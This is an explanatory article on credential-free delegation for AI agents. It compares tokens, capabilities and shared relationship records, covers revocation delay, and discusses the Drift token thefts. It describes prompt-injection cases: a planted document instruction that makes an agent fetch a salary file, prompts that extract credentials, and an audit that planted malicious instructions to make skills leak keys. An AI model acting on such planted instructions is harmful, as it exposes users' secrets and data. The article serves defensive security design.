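# Delegating authority to AI agents without giving them credentials

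## What does it mean to give an agent authority without a credential?

Credential-free delegation lets a software agent act for someone without holding reusable secrets. A credential is any data whose possession gets requests accepted, such as a password, an access token, a signing key, or an API key (a long string that a program sends with each call to an online service). An agent usually holds a copy of one. Credential-free designs keep the authority elsewhere: in a record that a service reads at each request, in a live reference that an operating system or language runtime protects, with a separate component (a custodian) that uses the secret for the agent, or on a server that the person or organisation behind the agent controls. These designs aim to let an owner change what the agent may do by editing one entry, and to leave an attacker who takes over the agent with nothing to copy and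 use elsewhere. They differ a good deal in how fully they achieve this.

Agents are systems that make decisions and take actions with limited human supervision, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In most current agents, the user states a goal and a large language model chooses which files to read and which tools to call, revising the plan as results come in. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that two routes to the same goal can use different resources, so permission for one route may not cover the other. As a result, nobody can specify in advance exactly what the agent will need.

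Agents are also poor places to keep a secret. A clever prompt may extract a credential from an agent, and tokens tend to turn up in logs and in the model's input, according to *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a working-group draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry body for identity standards. Many agents exist for only seconds, so opening an account for each is impractical. The prospect of punishment does not deter them either. Zagidulin and Caballero conclude that a more predictable component outside the agent should hold any signing key and use it on the agent's behalf.

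A small example makes the designs easier to compare. Alice lets a planner agent edit a project folder. The planner passes read access to a reader agent, which summarises documents. Later, Alice changes the planner's permission from "edit" to "read". The planner's attempts to edit should then fail, but the reader should keep its read access.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

When the planner asks to change a file, the service that stores the folder must authenticate the requester and decide whether to authorise the change. Authentication establishes who is making the request. Authorisation is the granting of access, as Saltzer and Schroeder defined it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Proof that a request comes from Alice's planner does not establish whether the planner may delete the folder. Booth and colleagues therefore ask the public separate questions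 about identifying, authenticating and authorising agents, and they list the handling of "on behalf of" delegation among the matters still to work out.

A system can also authorise a request with little regard for who sent it. In a companion report, DIF proposes requiring proof that the request is authorised instead of asking "Who are you?" Most practical designs for agents need some proof of identity as well as proof of authorisation, because somebody has to answer for what the agent did. The system may therefore still need to identify a credential-free agent, and the agent's surroundings (the machine it runs on, or a helper program beside it) can confirm which agent it is without giving it a key.

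An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word more broadly, for any entity to which a system grants authorisations, and older texts follow them. A party's authority is everything it may cause to happen, and a permission is one part of that authority, such as "read the project folder".

Alice can pass authority to the planner openly or by letting it pose as her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one token for another, calls the first delegation and the second impersonation. Under impersonation, the planner receives Alice's rights within some context, and services there cannot tell it from Alice. Under delegation, the planner keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that it acts as Alice's representative. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents often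 impersonate their users, for instance by using a web browser where the user is already logged in, and that outside services cannot detect this. It favours fixing this with a token that names both the user and the agent.

If Alice pastes her own token into the planner's prompt, the planner impersonates her. She then cannot withdraw its access without withdrawing her own, as Zagidulin and Caballero observe, and the log shows only Alice. With delegation, the token names both Alice and the planner, so the log shows both and she can manage the planner's access separately. But that token is still a credential, and a thief may still be able to use it.

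### Access lists and capabilities

Computer scientists have long described permissions with a table that has a row for each party and a column for each resource. Suppose that the reader agent also works for the finance department, which has let it read a payroll folder. The table for the example would then be:

| | Project folder | Payroll folder |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | read, edit | none |
| Planner | read, edit | none |
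| Reader | read | read |

An access control list stores one column of the table alongside the resource. When a request for the project folder arrives, the system looks for the requester on the folder's list. In a capability system, each party holds its own row of the table as a set of capabilities. Each capability both names a resource and carries permission to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that, when presented, proves the presenter is allowed access.

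Since both arrangements store the same table, many textbooks treated them as equivalent. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that they are equivalent only while the table stays fixed, because a fixed table leaves out how permissions change, who may change them, and what a request has to contain. With an access list, the request contains only the resource's name, and the system uses the requester's identity to decide whether to allow it. The paper calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. It compares this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself if the person walking up to it is on the list. For example, when a program opens a file on a Unix computer, it gives a file name, and the call succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under.

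Access lists make permission easy to withdraw. The owner deletes an entry, and the next request fails. Tickets are harder to revoke because, in the simplest designs, a holder can copy them and pass them on, and the owner has no record of where the copies went. However, a ticket sent with a request shows which permission the requester means to use, and an access list has no place for that information.

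### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the standard illustration of why this matters. It describes events from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The story is "nearly true", with inessential details changed. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers also wanted to know which language features people used, so they had the compiler write statistics to a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

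The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered and rejected the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write output files in other directories, but users had good reason to send output there. It could refuse to write anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to the directory might legitimately want a file in it. It could check for the billing file alone, but that would leave other sensitive files exposed, and the programmers would have to revise the compiler for every new one. The code for writing debugging output was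 correct until somebody added the licence, and anyone trying to catch the problem in advance would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the user who ran it and from its licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare tried adding a system call that let a program switch between the two, but some programs needed more than two, and permissions other than file access needed the same treatment. This form of the problem does not arise with capabilities. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging file. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not supply one.

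A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. DIF's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* illustrates the problem with a backup agent that calls a separate copying service. If the customer names a destination that belongs to the copying service's owner, the service overwrites its owner's data, because it has permission to write there even though the customer does not.

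The same thing can happen to Alice's agents. Suppose a document in the project folder contains a planted instruction to fetch a salary file, and the planner forwards the file's name to the reader. The reader is allowed to read the payroll folder for the finance department, so an access list lets the request through, and a salary file ends up in Alice's project.

Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, states the condition that this breaks. Treat a permission as a pair (*o*, *r*) of an operation and a resource, and write *C*₀ for the set of pairs with which a task begins, *C*₁ for the set after one handover, and so on. Each handover may keep or shrink the set, never enlarge it:

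*C*ₙ ⊆ … ⊆ *C*₁ ⊆ *C*₀

Passing on less authority than one holds is called attenuation. In the example, *C*₀ contains (read, project) and (edit, project), and the reader's set contains only (read, project). The pair (read, payroll) is not in *C*₀, so no step of Alice's task may use it, whatever the reader may do for other people. Gallo argues more broadly that the same agent with the same key can make two requests of which only one is legitimate, and that the difference lies in the history behind each request. This is hard to enforce in a running system, because the system has to check every effect and trace it back to the request that caused it.

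### Copying authority and referring to it

When Alice first grants access, one way to record her decision is to write "the planner may edit the project folder" into a signed token and give it to the planner. The planner then holds a copy of the decision. If Alice later changes "edit" to "read" in her own record, the token still contains "edit", and a service that trusts the token will keep accepting writes until the token expires. If the planner has meanwhile obtained another token for the reader, there are two copies to revoke. Jones and colleagues state that a token exchange is a one-time event that does not tightly link the new token to the old, and they leave propagating revocations to each implementation.

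Alternatively, the system can keep what Alice allows in a single record. The planner presents its identity, or a handle that contains no permissions, and the service checks the record. When Alice edits the record, the change takes effect at the next lookup. However, every request then requires a lookup, and the record has to be reachable.

It is easy to confuse this distinction with the one between holding a credential and holding none. Two tests keep them apart.

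In the theft test, a hypothetical attacker copies everything the agent holds, including its files and the text in the model's context, to another machine. The design fails if any service would accept requests the attacker makes from there. The test covers only reuse on another machine. Under any of these designs, an attacker who stays inside a hijacked agent can misuse whatever the agent can access at that moment.

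A design passes the edit test if each check consults a record that one edit changes. The test doesn't measure how quickly the edit takes effect. A service that caches an answer for a minute can keep acting on it for up to a minute after the edit, and that delay needs to be measured separately.

| Design | What the agent holds | Would it work for a thief? | Does each check consult a record that one edit changes? |
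|---|---|---|---|
| API key | A long-lived secret string | Yes | Often, but the edit applies to everyone who shares the key |
| Self-contained token | A signed statement of permissions | Yes, in the common bearer form, until it expires | No |
| Opaque token looked up at a server | A string with no permissions written in it | Yes, in the bearer form, until it expires or someone cancels it | Yes |
| Capability certificate | A signed document, often with a matching key | Yes, if no key is needed or the agent holds the key | No; a status check can cancel the certificate but not reword it |
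| Live reference | A handle that works only inside its own system | No | Yes, if the reference leads through an object the delegator can alter |
| Custodian | No reusable secret, only a way to reach the custodian | No | Depends on what the custodian consults |

A bearer token works for whoever presents it. Binding the token to a key, so that each request needs a fresh signature, stops a thief who intercepts only the token. It does little against a thief who copies the whole agent with the key inside, so Zagidulin and Caballero want the key kept outside the agent.

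The API key's row is the most likely to surprise readers. The key does badly on theft, but the operator of the service can often edit its permissions on the server, and the change applies from the next call. The edit also affects everything else that uses the key. If the planner, the reader and a nightly backup script all share one key, changing it from "edit" to "read" stops the backups too. Issuing a separate key to each agent solves that problem but doesn't change the result of the theft test.

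Removing the secret from an agent and making its permissions editable are separate engineering tasks, and all four combinations of test results occur. An API key used by one agent passes the edit test but fails the theft test. A self-contained bearer token fails both, and a live reference with an alterable object in its path passes both. A custodian that holds a signed token valid for a week passes the theft test because the agent never sees the token, but fails the edit test because the token's wording stays fixed for the week.

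Hardy's compiler would have passed both tests. It held no password or token that a user could steal, and the operating system checked its licence each time it opened a file, so a single change would have revoked it. The compiler still destroyed the billing records. A design can therefore do well on theft and editing while remaining fully exposed to the confused deputy problem.

### Two words that need care

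The term "capability" covers mechanisms that give very different results under the edit test. Zagidulin and Caballero list five main kinds: capabilities that hardware protects, object references that a platform enforces, opaque tokens, certificates, and systems that rely on encryption alone. They note that a certificate contains the details of the permission. With hardware-protected capabilities, platform references and opaque tokens, the details are stored elsewhere and the holder has only a reference to them.

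Miller and colleagues argued that only live object references are true capabilities, because the major capability systems built up to that time worked that way. They classed signed certificates with copyable keys. Others have not adopted this narrower definition, and current proposals for agents routinely call signed documents "capabilities". Below, an object capability is a live reference that a runtime or operating system enforces, and a capability certificate is a signed document with its permissions written in it.

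Of these two, only the live reference passes the edit test naturally, and even then the delegator has to plan for it. Miller and colleagues conceded that nobody can reach into another program and remove a reference it already holds. Alice can instead give the planner a reference to a go-between object that forwards requests to the folder, and keep for herself the means of switching the go-between off. Once she does, the reference stops working for the planner and for any agent the planner passed it to. A signed certificate has no go-between to switch off. Its issuer can declare it void or wait for it to expire, and must then issue another one with "read" in place of "edit".

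"Participant-held" authority describes arrangements in which a party to the work keeps the record of authority and others consult it. The term has no agreed definition, and designs that fit it go by other names. Zagidulin and Caballero review one such design, AAuth, an early draft protocol for agents. Each person in AAuth chooses a "Person Server", which handles consent and brokers authorisation for that person's agents. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a design in which an organisation keeps a versioned record of who may commit it to what. The design determines an agent's authority from the same record that governs human staff, then issues a single-use credential, so it does not eliminate credentials.

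Other systems are borderline cases. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes one, Overlaying Governance, which operates within a single trust domain. At each check, it works out an agent's authority from a graph of relationships rather than from a token. Any person who holds a permission there can start a chain of delegation, and the owner of the data has no separate say. Whether to call the system participant-held or simply a shared record depends on who controls the graph.

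## What goes wrong when permissions are copied into tokens and keys?

OAuth is the usual way to let an application use someone's account without giving it the password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) describes the practice OAuth replaced. Applications stored users' passwords, typically in plain text, and gained far more access than they needed. A user who wanted to cut off one application had to change the password, which cut off all the others too. The 2.1 framework, a working draft of the successor to OAuth 2.0 (2012), drops features that proved insecure.

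### From consent to use

In OAuth's terms, Alice is the resource owner, the planner is the client, and the service that stores the project folder is the resource server. An authorisation server issues access tokens once Alice approves. The company that stores the folder may run this server itself or rely on someone else's. A typical exchange goes as follows:

1. The planner's software sends Alice's browser to the authorisation server with a request for permission to edit the folder.
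2. Alice signs in there, so the planner never sees her password, and approves the request.
3. The authorisation server sends a short-lived code back through the browser. The planner's software trades the code for an access token, and proves that it is the same program that made the request.
4. The planner attaches the access token to every request it sends to the folder service.
5. The folder service checks the token and carries out the request.

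The authorisation server often issues a refresh token as well. The planner can trade this for new access tokens without asking Alice again.

Alice's permissions are consulted only when the authorisation server creates a token. Hardt and colleagues present this as an advantage because each service then only has to check the token. Otherwise, every service would need an up-to-date copy of the access policies or would have to call a central policy server at each request.

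### Tokens that services read and tokens that they look up

A self-contained token has the permissions written in it, along with an expiry time and the authorisation server's signature. The most common format is the JSON Web Token (JWT). The folder service verifies the signature with its copy of the authorisation server's public key, so it can accept or reject a request without contacting another service.

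Suppose the planner receives a one-hour token for "edit" at 10:00, and Alice changes the permission to "read" at 10:05. At 10:30 the planner tries to change a file. The signature is genuine and the token has not expired, so the folder service accepts the change, and will keep accepting changes until 11:00. The signature proves that the authorisation server issued the token and that nobody has altered it, but not that Alice still allows the planner to edit.

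An opaque token contains no permissions, so the folder service sends it to the authorisation server, which returns the token's status and usually its permissions. In OAuth, this lookup is called introspection. If Alice revokes the token at 10:05, the next lookup will show that it is no longer active. If she instead changes "edit" to "read", the authorisation server may still return the permissions it stored at 10:00. Her change takes effect only if the server checks her current settings, or cancels the old token and makes the planner obtain a new one.

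With either type of token, revocation requests go to the authorisation server. As Zagidulin and Caballero note in their comparison of protocols, a service that verifies JWTs locally keeps accepting a revoked token until it expires. A settings page may therefore list the planner as disconnected while the planner is still editing files.

### Chains of exchanged tokens

When the planner passes work to the reader, the planner's software can use token exchange to get a token for the reader. It sends the authorisation server a subject token representing Alice, and may add an actor token representing the party that will act for her. The server returns a new token, which can have narrower permissions. The standard does not tie the new token closely to the old one, so cancelling the planner's token may not cancel the reader's.

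Refresh tokens can prolong the problem. Jones and colleagues do not expect servers to issue them in most exchanges, but allow them when a client needs access after the original credential is no longer valid. An agent that works overnight while its user is offline could easily be such a client.

On the OAuth working group's mailing list, Chiradeep (2026) described the consequences for chains of agents. If a user withdraws consent for one agent, the authorisation server can refuse new delegations, but tokens already held by agents further down the chain remain valid until they expire. An agent may also be able to refresh its token after the user has revoked its delegation, because refreshing does not require it to present the original subject and actor tokens again. Jeff Lombardo, a security architect at Amazon Web Services, agreed about revocation but replied that servers already have several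 ways to check for it and that issuing refresh tokens is a risk decision for each server. Chiradeep answered that developers will not assess a risk that no specification mentions, and knew of no mainstream authorisation server that validates the integrity of a delegation chain. Chiradeep and Lombardo agreed about how the protocol behaves but differed over how much of the remedy the standard should spell out.

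Automatically cancelling the whole chain can also be wrong. If Alice changes the planner's permission from "edit" to "read", the reader should keep its read access, but cancelling every token derived from the planner's would stop it needlessly. If she dismisses the planner altogether, she probably wants the reader to stop too. To handle both cases, the server must record who delegated what to whom and compare each surviving token with what Alice now allows.

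### How long an old permission lasts

Withdrawal delay is the time between an edit that removes authority and the last action the old authority allows. For tokens that services verify locally, the delay depends on the token's lifetime.

Suppose a company runs many agents under one rule, every token lasts *L* minutes, and the agents renew their tokens at evenly spread times. When the company tightens the rule, the existing tokens have *L*/2 minutes left on average and *L* at most. After *t* minutes, a fraction 1 − *t*/*L* of the agents can still use the old permission. With 60-minute tokens, three-quarters of the agents can still use it after 15 minutes.

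Shorter lifetimes reduce the delay but require more renewals. If there are *N* agents, the authorisation server handles 60*N*/*L* renewals an hour. For 1,000 agents, the figures are:

| Token lifetime | Average delay | Longest delay | Renewals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 1,000 |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes | 4,000 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 12,000 |
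| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 60,000 |

Halving the average delay doubles the number of renewals. Twelve thousand renewals an hour is only about three a second, a light load for most servers. Outages are a more serious problem. If the authorisation server goes down for five minutes, about one agent in twelve loses access with 60-minute tokens, compared with every agent with five-minute tokens.

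These figures apply if the server reads the current rule at each renewal. If it instead renews tokens based on the original consent, the edit may never reach the agents.

### How tokens and keys leak

A stolen token is worse than an out-of-date one because the person using it may never have had permission. The best evidence on how agents leak credentials comes from an audit of skills, which are add-on packages of written instructions and scripts for agents. Many agent frameworks run skills directly on the user's computer, where they can read stored passwords and keys.

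*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a random sample of 17,022 skills from a snapshot of SkillsMP, a public marketplace that then had 170,226. The researchers searched the sample for credential-related terms, then analysed the instructions and code for places where a skill might expose a credential, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment with a Claude Code agent and fake credentials, each uniquely marked so that they could trace any leak. Each candidate ran three times with an ordinary task and three times with a malicious instruction planted in content that the skill would process. Three reviewers then checked the behaviour of the 1,427 skills that had acted suspiciously against their documentation.

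The researchers confirmed credential leakage in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 437 leaked through carelessness and 83 were malicious. More than half of the careless skills (237) leaked mainly when the researchers planted a malicious instruction, and behaved normally in at least two of their three ordinary runs.

The 437 careless skills contained 1,371 separate issues, and 1,007 of those (73.5%) involved exposure through output, mostly debugging messages. Programmers often print a variable to check that their code works and forget to remove the line. In ordinary software the message appears in a terminal window, but an agent framework captures it and adds it to the language model's context, where someone can retrieve it with the right question. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and its refresh token.

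Developers had written credentials, most often API keys, directly into the files of 107 of the careless skills, some of which also leaked credentials through output. Developers fixed 91.6% of these cases after the researchers reported them, but the removed secrets survived in more than 50 independent copies of the code. A key deleted from a file keeps working until it expires or the service that issued it cancels it, and many API keys have no expiry date. About 72% of the cases showed signs that the developer had used an AI coding assistant, but it is hard to draw a conclusion from this without knowing how many of the harmless skills were also written with one.

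The audit covers a single marketplace, and the 3.1% may well be an undercount because the code analysis handled only Python and JavaScript and did not follow secrets copied from one variable to another. However, many of the confirmed leaks only put a secret into the model's context, where an attacker could get at it, and are not evidence that anyone did.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Attackers used stolen tokens on a large scale in August 2025. The sales software firm Salesloft operates Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections. According to a Salesloft statement quoted in the Infosecurity Magazine article *Salesloft*, an attacker got into the company's GitHub account between March and June, later entered Drift's cloud environment,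 and took the tokens from there.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat intelligence group, reports that the attacker used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The attacker then searched the data for more credentials, such as cloud access keys and passwords. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

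Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack. The attacker first entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days learning how the data was organised. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, three days after they revoked the tokens. Customers had sometimes pasted secrets into their support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

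The attacker stole the tokens from the company that ran the chat agent and used them from other machines, including rented cloud servers, without needing to trick the agent. The theft test describes this situation. The case offers less support for worries about out-of-date permissions, because Cloudflare saw no activity from the attacker after the revocation, and most of the damage came from the 12 days before it.

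The web hosting company Vercel (2026) traced a similar intrusion in April 2026 to Context.ai, a third-party AI tool that one of its employees used, although Vercel itself was not a customer. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to continue the intrusion. Context.ai said that the attacker appeared to have used a compromised OAuth token to get in, according to The Hacker News (2026).

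### What the repairs fix

**Short lifetimes** limit how long an out-of-date or stolen access token works. They would have done little to protect Cloudflare, since the attacker copied the support cases in less than four minutes and could have finished before a five-minute token expired. Refresh tokens weaken the protection, because a thief who holds one, along with anything else the server requires for renewal, can keep obtaining new access tokens. But long tasks depend on refresh tokens. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that an agent's work may outlast its first access token, and calls for ways to renew tokens without giving the agent more access than it needs. It considers OAuth 2.1 adequate for agents that work within one organisation while the user is present, but less adequate for agents that cross organisations or run unattended.

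**Binding a token to a key** makes the token useless on its own. The client generates a pair of keys, and the authorisation server ties the token to the public one. In DPoP, the most common version for web services, the client uses the private key to sign a short statement of the address it is calling and the time with every request. The service rejects any request without a valid signature. This would prevent misuse of many of the tokens leaked in the skills audit, where a program printed a token but not a private key. Chiradeep points out that DPoP also requires a signature when a client refreshes its token.

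In the Drift case, though, the attacker could probably have copied any keys stored in the same cloud environment as the tokens. Keeping the keys in hardware that can't export them, or with a custodian that signs for the agent, would prevent this. Even then, an attacker inside the agent's system could request signatures until the intrusion ended. Binding also doesn't change what the token permits, so Alice's edit doesn't reach the folder service any sooner.

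With **lookup at use**, the folder service checks the token with the authorisation server at every request, so a cancelled token fails at the next one. A thief can still use a stolen bearer token until somebody notices the theft and cancels it, which took 12 days in the Drift case.

The load on the authorisation server depends on how busy the agents are. If 1,000 agents each make one request a second, the server must answer 3.6 million lookups an hour, compared with 12,000 renewals if they use five-minute tokens. For an agent that makes fewer than 12 requests an hour, looking up each one takes less traffic than renewing a five-minute token around the clock. Services can reduce the load by caching answers, but changes to permissions then take effect after a short delay.

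**Revocation signals** let a service keep verifying tokens locally while still receiving notice of cancellations. In the mailing-list discussion, Lombardo named two methods. With a status list, the issuer publishes the current status of its tokens, and services download the list periodically. With the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, one service sends others a message when something relevant happens, such as the end of a login session.

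Both sides have to support the same mechanism, and the receiving service has to match each message to the tokens it accepts. If a message is lost or a copy of the list is out of date, the token keeps working. Zagidulin and Caballero found that revocation depended on a network connection in every system they compared, including those that can grant and verify permissions offline. These signals mainly cancel access, so the authorisation server must still issue a new token to replace "edit" with "read".

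**Agent-specific delegation tokens** address a different weakness, which is that services often cannot tell an agent from its user. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose an extension to OpenID Connect, the login system built on OAuth. Alice signs in with her identity provider and registers the planner there. The planner then works with three tokens:

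- A user ID token from the identity provider contains information about Alice, as in an ordinary login.
- An agent ID token identifies the planner and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- A delegation token, which Alice signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the planner may do for her. It should also include an expiry time or the address of a server that reports whether she has revoked it.

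A service that receives all three can verify that the user is an agent, whom it acts for, and what that person authorised. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a text-only agent to review patient records. If the agent logs in as the doctor, the records system treats it as able to assess everything in the file, including a video examination. If the system had a description of the agent's limits, it could refer the video to a person.

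Under the proposal, Alice could also describe the limits in ordinary language, have a language model turn the description into formal rules, and check the rules before approving them. South and colleagues do not think ordinary-language instructions are reliable enough to enforce without formal rules. Their paper presents a design with examples and a legal analysis, but reports no trial of the design.

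The delegation token makes the planner accountable, but it is still a signed copy of Alice's decision. If she changes "edit" to "read", she has to sign a new token and revoke the old one. A revocation address helps only if services check it, which brings back the lookup that self-contained tokens were meant to avoid. South and colleagues also mention User-Managed Access, an extension of OAuth that could suit people with several agents. Alice would set her rules in one place, and the system would pass them on to all her agents.

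## How can every check read one shared record?

A service can look up a token to find out whether it is still active, but the result may not reflect what Alice allows now. The service can instead consult a shared record to see whether the planner may edit the folder, and use any token the planner holds only as proof of identity. One way to organise such a record is relationship-based access control, which stores facts about how people, agents and resources are connected and works out permissions from them at each check.

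### Facts, rules and checks

Each fact is a triple of an object, a relation and a subject. One triple might record that the project folder has Alice as an editor. Another might record that a budget document has the project folder as its parent. This second triple gives nobody access by itself. Rules turn the facts into permissions. For example, anyone who can edit a folder can also read it, and anyone who can read a folder can read the documents inside it. To decide whether Alice can read the budget, the system goes from the document to its parent folder, then to the folder's editors, where it finds her.

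For any object *o* and relation *ℓ*, the facts and rules together determine a set of parties, Users(*o*, *ℓ*). A check asks whether a particular party *u* belongs to that set:

Check(*u*, *ℓ*, *o*) is true exactly when *u* ∈ Users(*o*, *ℓ*)

The system doesn't need to store this set, because it can work it out from the current facts. If Alice stops being an editor of the folder, she loses access to every document she could reach only through it, and nobody has to edit the documents' own entries.

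Google's Zanzibar, the best-known system of this kind, handles permissions for services such as Drive, Calendar, Photos and YouTube (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, *Zanzibar*, 2019). In Zanzibar, the triples are called relation tuples and take the form `folder:project#editor@alice`. The subject can also be a set of users, so `folder:project#viewer@group:design#member` lets every member of the design group view the folder. A rule can use an object's own triples, another relation of the same object, or a relation of a linked object such as a parent folder. It can combine the resulting sets by union, intersection or exclusion.

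At the time of the paper, Zanzibar stored more than two trillion access control lists and handled millions of checks a second. It answered 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds and was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years. To achieve this, it keeps copies of the data around the world, so a check may read a slightly old copy unless the service asks for a fresher one. These figures come from ordinary file sharing and similar uses, where permissions probably change much less often than they would if agents were continually delegating to one another.

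Pang and colleagues also describe a query that lists everyone who has a given permission on an object. With a similar query, Alice could find out which agents can currently edit her folder, including those the planner brought in without telling her.

### Agents and tasks in OpenFGA

OpenFGA, an open-source system based on Zanzibar, lets a triple include a condition, such as an expiry time, that OpenFGA evaluates at each check. Its documentation page *AI Agent Authorization* recommends giving each agent its own identity in the record, with only the permissions it needs.

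OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization* describes a model that gives permissions to tasks. An agent starts with no permissions. When a task begins, the application writes triples for the tools and resources the task needs, and it deletes them when the task ends. If a user allows something "for this session", the triple covers every task in the session, while "always allow" covers all of that agent's tasks. A condition can limit a permission to ten minutes or to two calls, but the application has to supply the current time or the number of calls so far with each check.

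In the simplest version of this model, any agent that names a task could use the task's permissions. To prevent this, the application can link each task to its agent and require the check to confirm both the task's permission and the link. A check for `task:1` then succeeds when `agent:1` is calling but fails when `agent:2` is. The application must separately check that the user still has access.

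When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, it can share its own task, along with all of that task's permissions, or the application can create a new task with fewer permissions. The guide's examples include no relation between tasks. So if Alice's application creates a separate task for the reader and later deletes the planner's task, the reader keeps its permissions until the application deletes them too. This suits Alice if she only wants to reduce the planner's access. If she wants to dismiss both agents, the application must track which tasks came from which.

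### Overlaying Governance

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, put the chain of delegation into the record itself. The authors, who work at a Huawei research centre in Germany, start from an existing set of rules for human users and add agents on top without rewriting it. Their design uses three new kinds of fact:

- A **delegation edge** records that a person has authorised an agent, or that one agent has authorised another.
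- A **session** represents a running instance of an agent.
- A **scope** is an area of work, such as a project or a department. Scopes can sit inside one another, and each folder belongs to one. A session placed in a department's scope also covers the projects within it.

An agent can use a permission on a resource only if it passes two tests. There must be an unbroken chain of delegation to it from a person who holds that permission, and it must have an active session in a scope that covers the resource. Ibrahim and Li express this as an intersection of sets. If *D*ᵣ(*o*) is the set of people who hold permission *r* on object *o* under the original rules, the extended set is:

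*D*ᵣ(*o*) ∪ (InScope(*o*) ∩ Chainᵣ(*o*))

InScope(*o*) contains the agents with a suitable session, and Chainᵣ(*o*) contains the agents reachable through delegation from someone in *D*ᵣ(*o*). The system recalculates both whenever an agent makes a request.

Delegation edges can carry conditions. Ibrahim and Li describe delegations that expire, work only in certain circumstances (such as from inside a company network), or cover only some actions or resources. A designer can limit the length of a delegation chain by defining a separate relation for each permitted number of steps. An organisation can also require several people to approve a delegation, but the system has to check their approval before it writes the edge.

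To do this, the paper proposes an Agent Controller Engine. Its relations writer adds and removes facts as users start tasks and agents pass on work. Enforcement points intercept each action, request a decision from the engine, and allow or block the action accordingly. The engine can accept OAuth tokens as evidence for facts such as "this agent acts for Alice", which it adds to the record, but it does not rely on a fixed list of permissions inside the token.

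The design passes the edit test. Whether it passes the theft test depends on how agents prove who they are. If the planner identifies itself with a bearer token, anyone who copies the token can do whatever the record currently allows the planner to do.

### Alice's folder as triples

The following record describes Alice's two agents. It labels each delegation with an action, so she can let the planner read without letting it edit.

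| | Object | Relation | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Project folder | editor | Alice |
| 2 | Alice | read delegate | Planner |
| 3 | Alice | edit delegate | Planner |
| 4 | Planner | read delegate | Reader |
| 5 | Session P | agent | Planner |
| 6 | Session R | agent | Reader |
| 7 | Project scope | session | Session P |
| 8 | Project scope | session | Session R |
| 9 | Project folder | scope | Project scope |

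Triples 5 to 9 put both agents in scope. Alice can edit the folder, so she can also read it. The chain for reading runs from Alice through the planner to the reader, but the chain for editing stops at the planner. The planner can therefore read and edit the folder, while the reader can only read it.

Alice now deletes triple 3. At the next check that reads the new record, no editing chain leads to the planner, and its attempt to change a file fails. The reading chain uses triples 2 and 4, which are still there, so both agents can continue to read. Other edits have different effects:

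| Edit to the original record | Planner can edit | Planner can read | Reader can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delete 2 and 3 | No | No | No |
| Delete 7 | No | No | Yes |
| Delete 1 | No | No | No |

Deleting triples 2 and 3 dismisses the planner and also stops the reader, because the reader's only path to Alice went through the planner. Deleting triple 7 ends the planner's session in the project but leaves the chain intact, so the reader can keep working. Deleting triple 1 removes Alice's own access, and therefore both agents' access.

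If Alice's colleague Bob can also read the folder and has delegated directly to the reader, the reader keeps its access through Bob when Alice dismisses the planner. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that makes this an explicit rule. A shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent path remains valid.

Deleting a delegation can also leave behind others that depended on it. After Alice deletes triples 2 and 3, triple 4 still records the planner's delegation to the reader. It has no effect for now, but if Alice hires the planner again next month and restores triple 2, the reader can read the folder again as soon as it has a session there, which she may not expect. Expiry times on delegation edges, or a routine that removes broken chains, would deal with this.

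### What the proof guarantees

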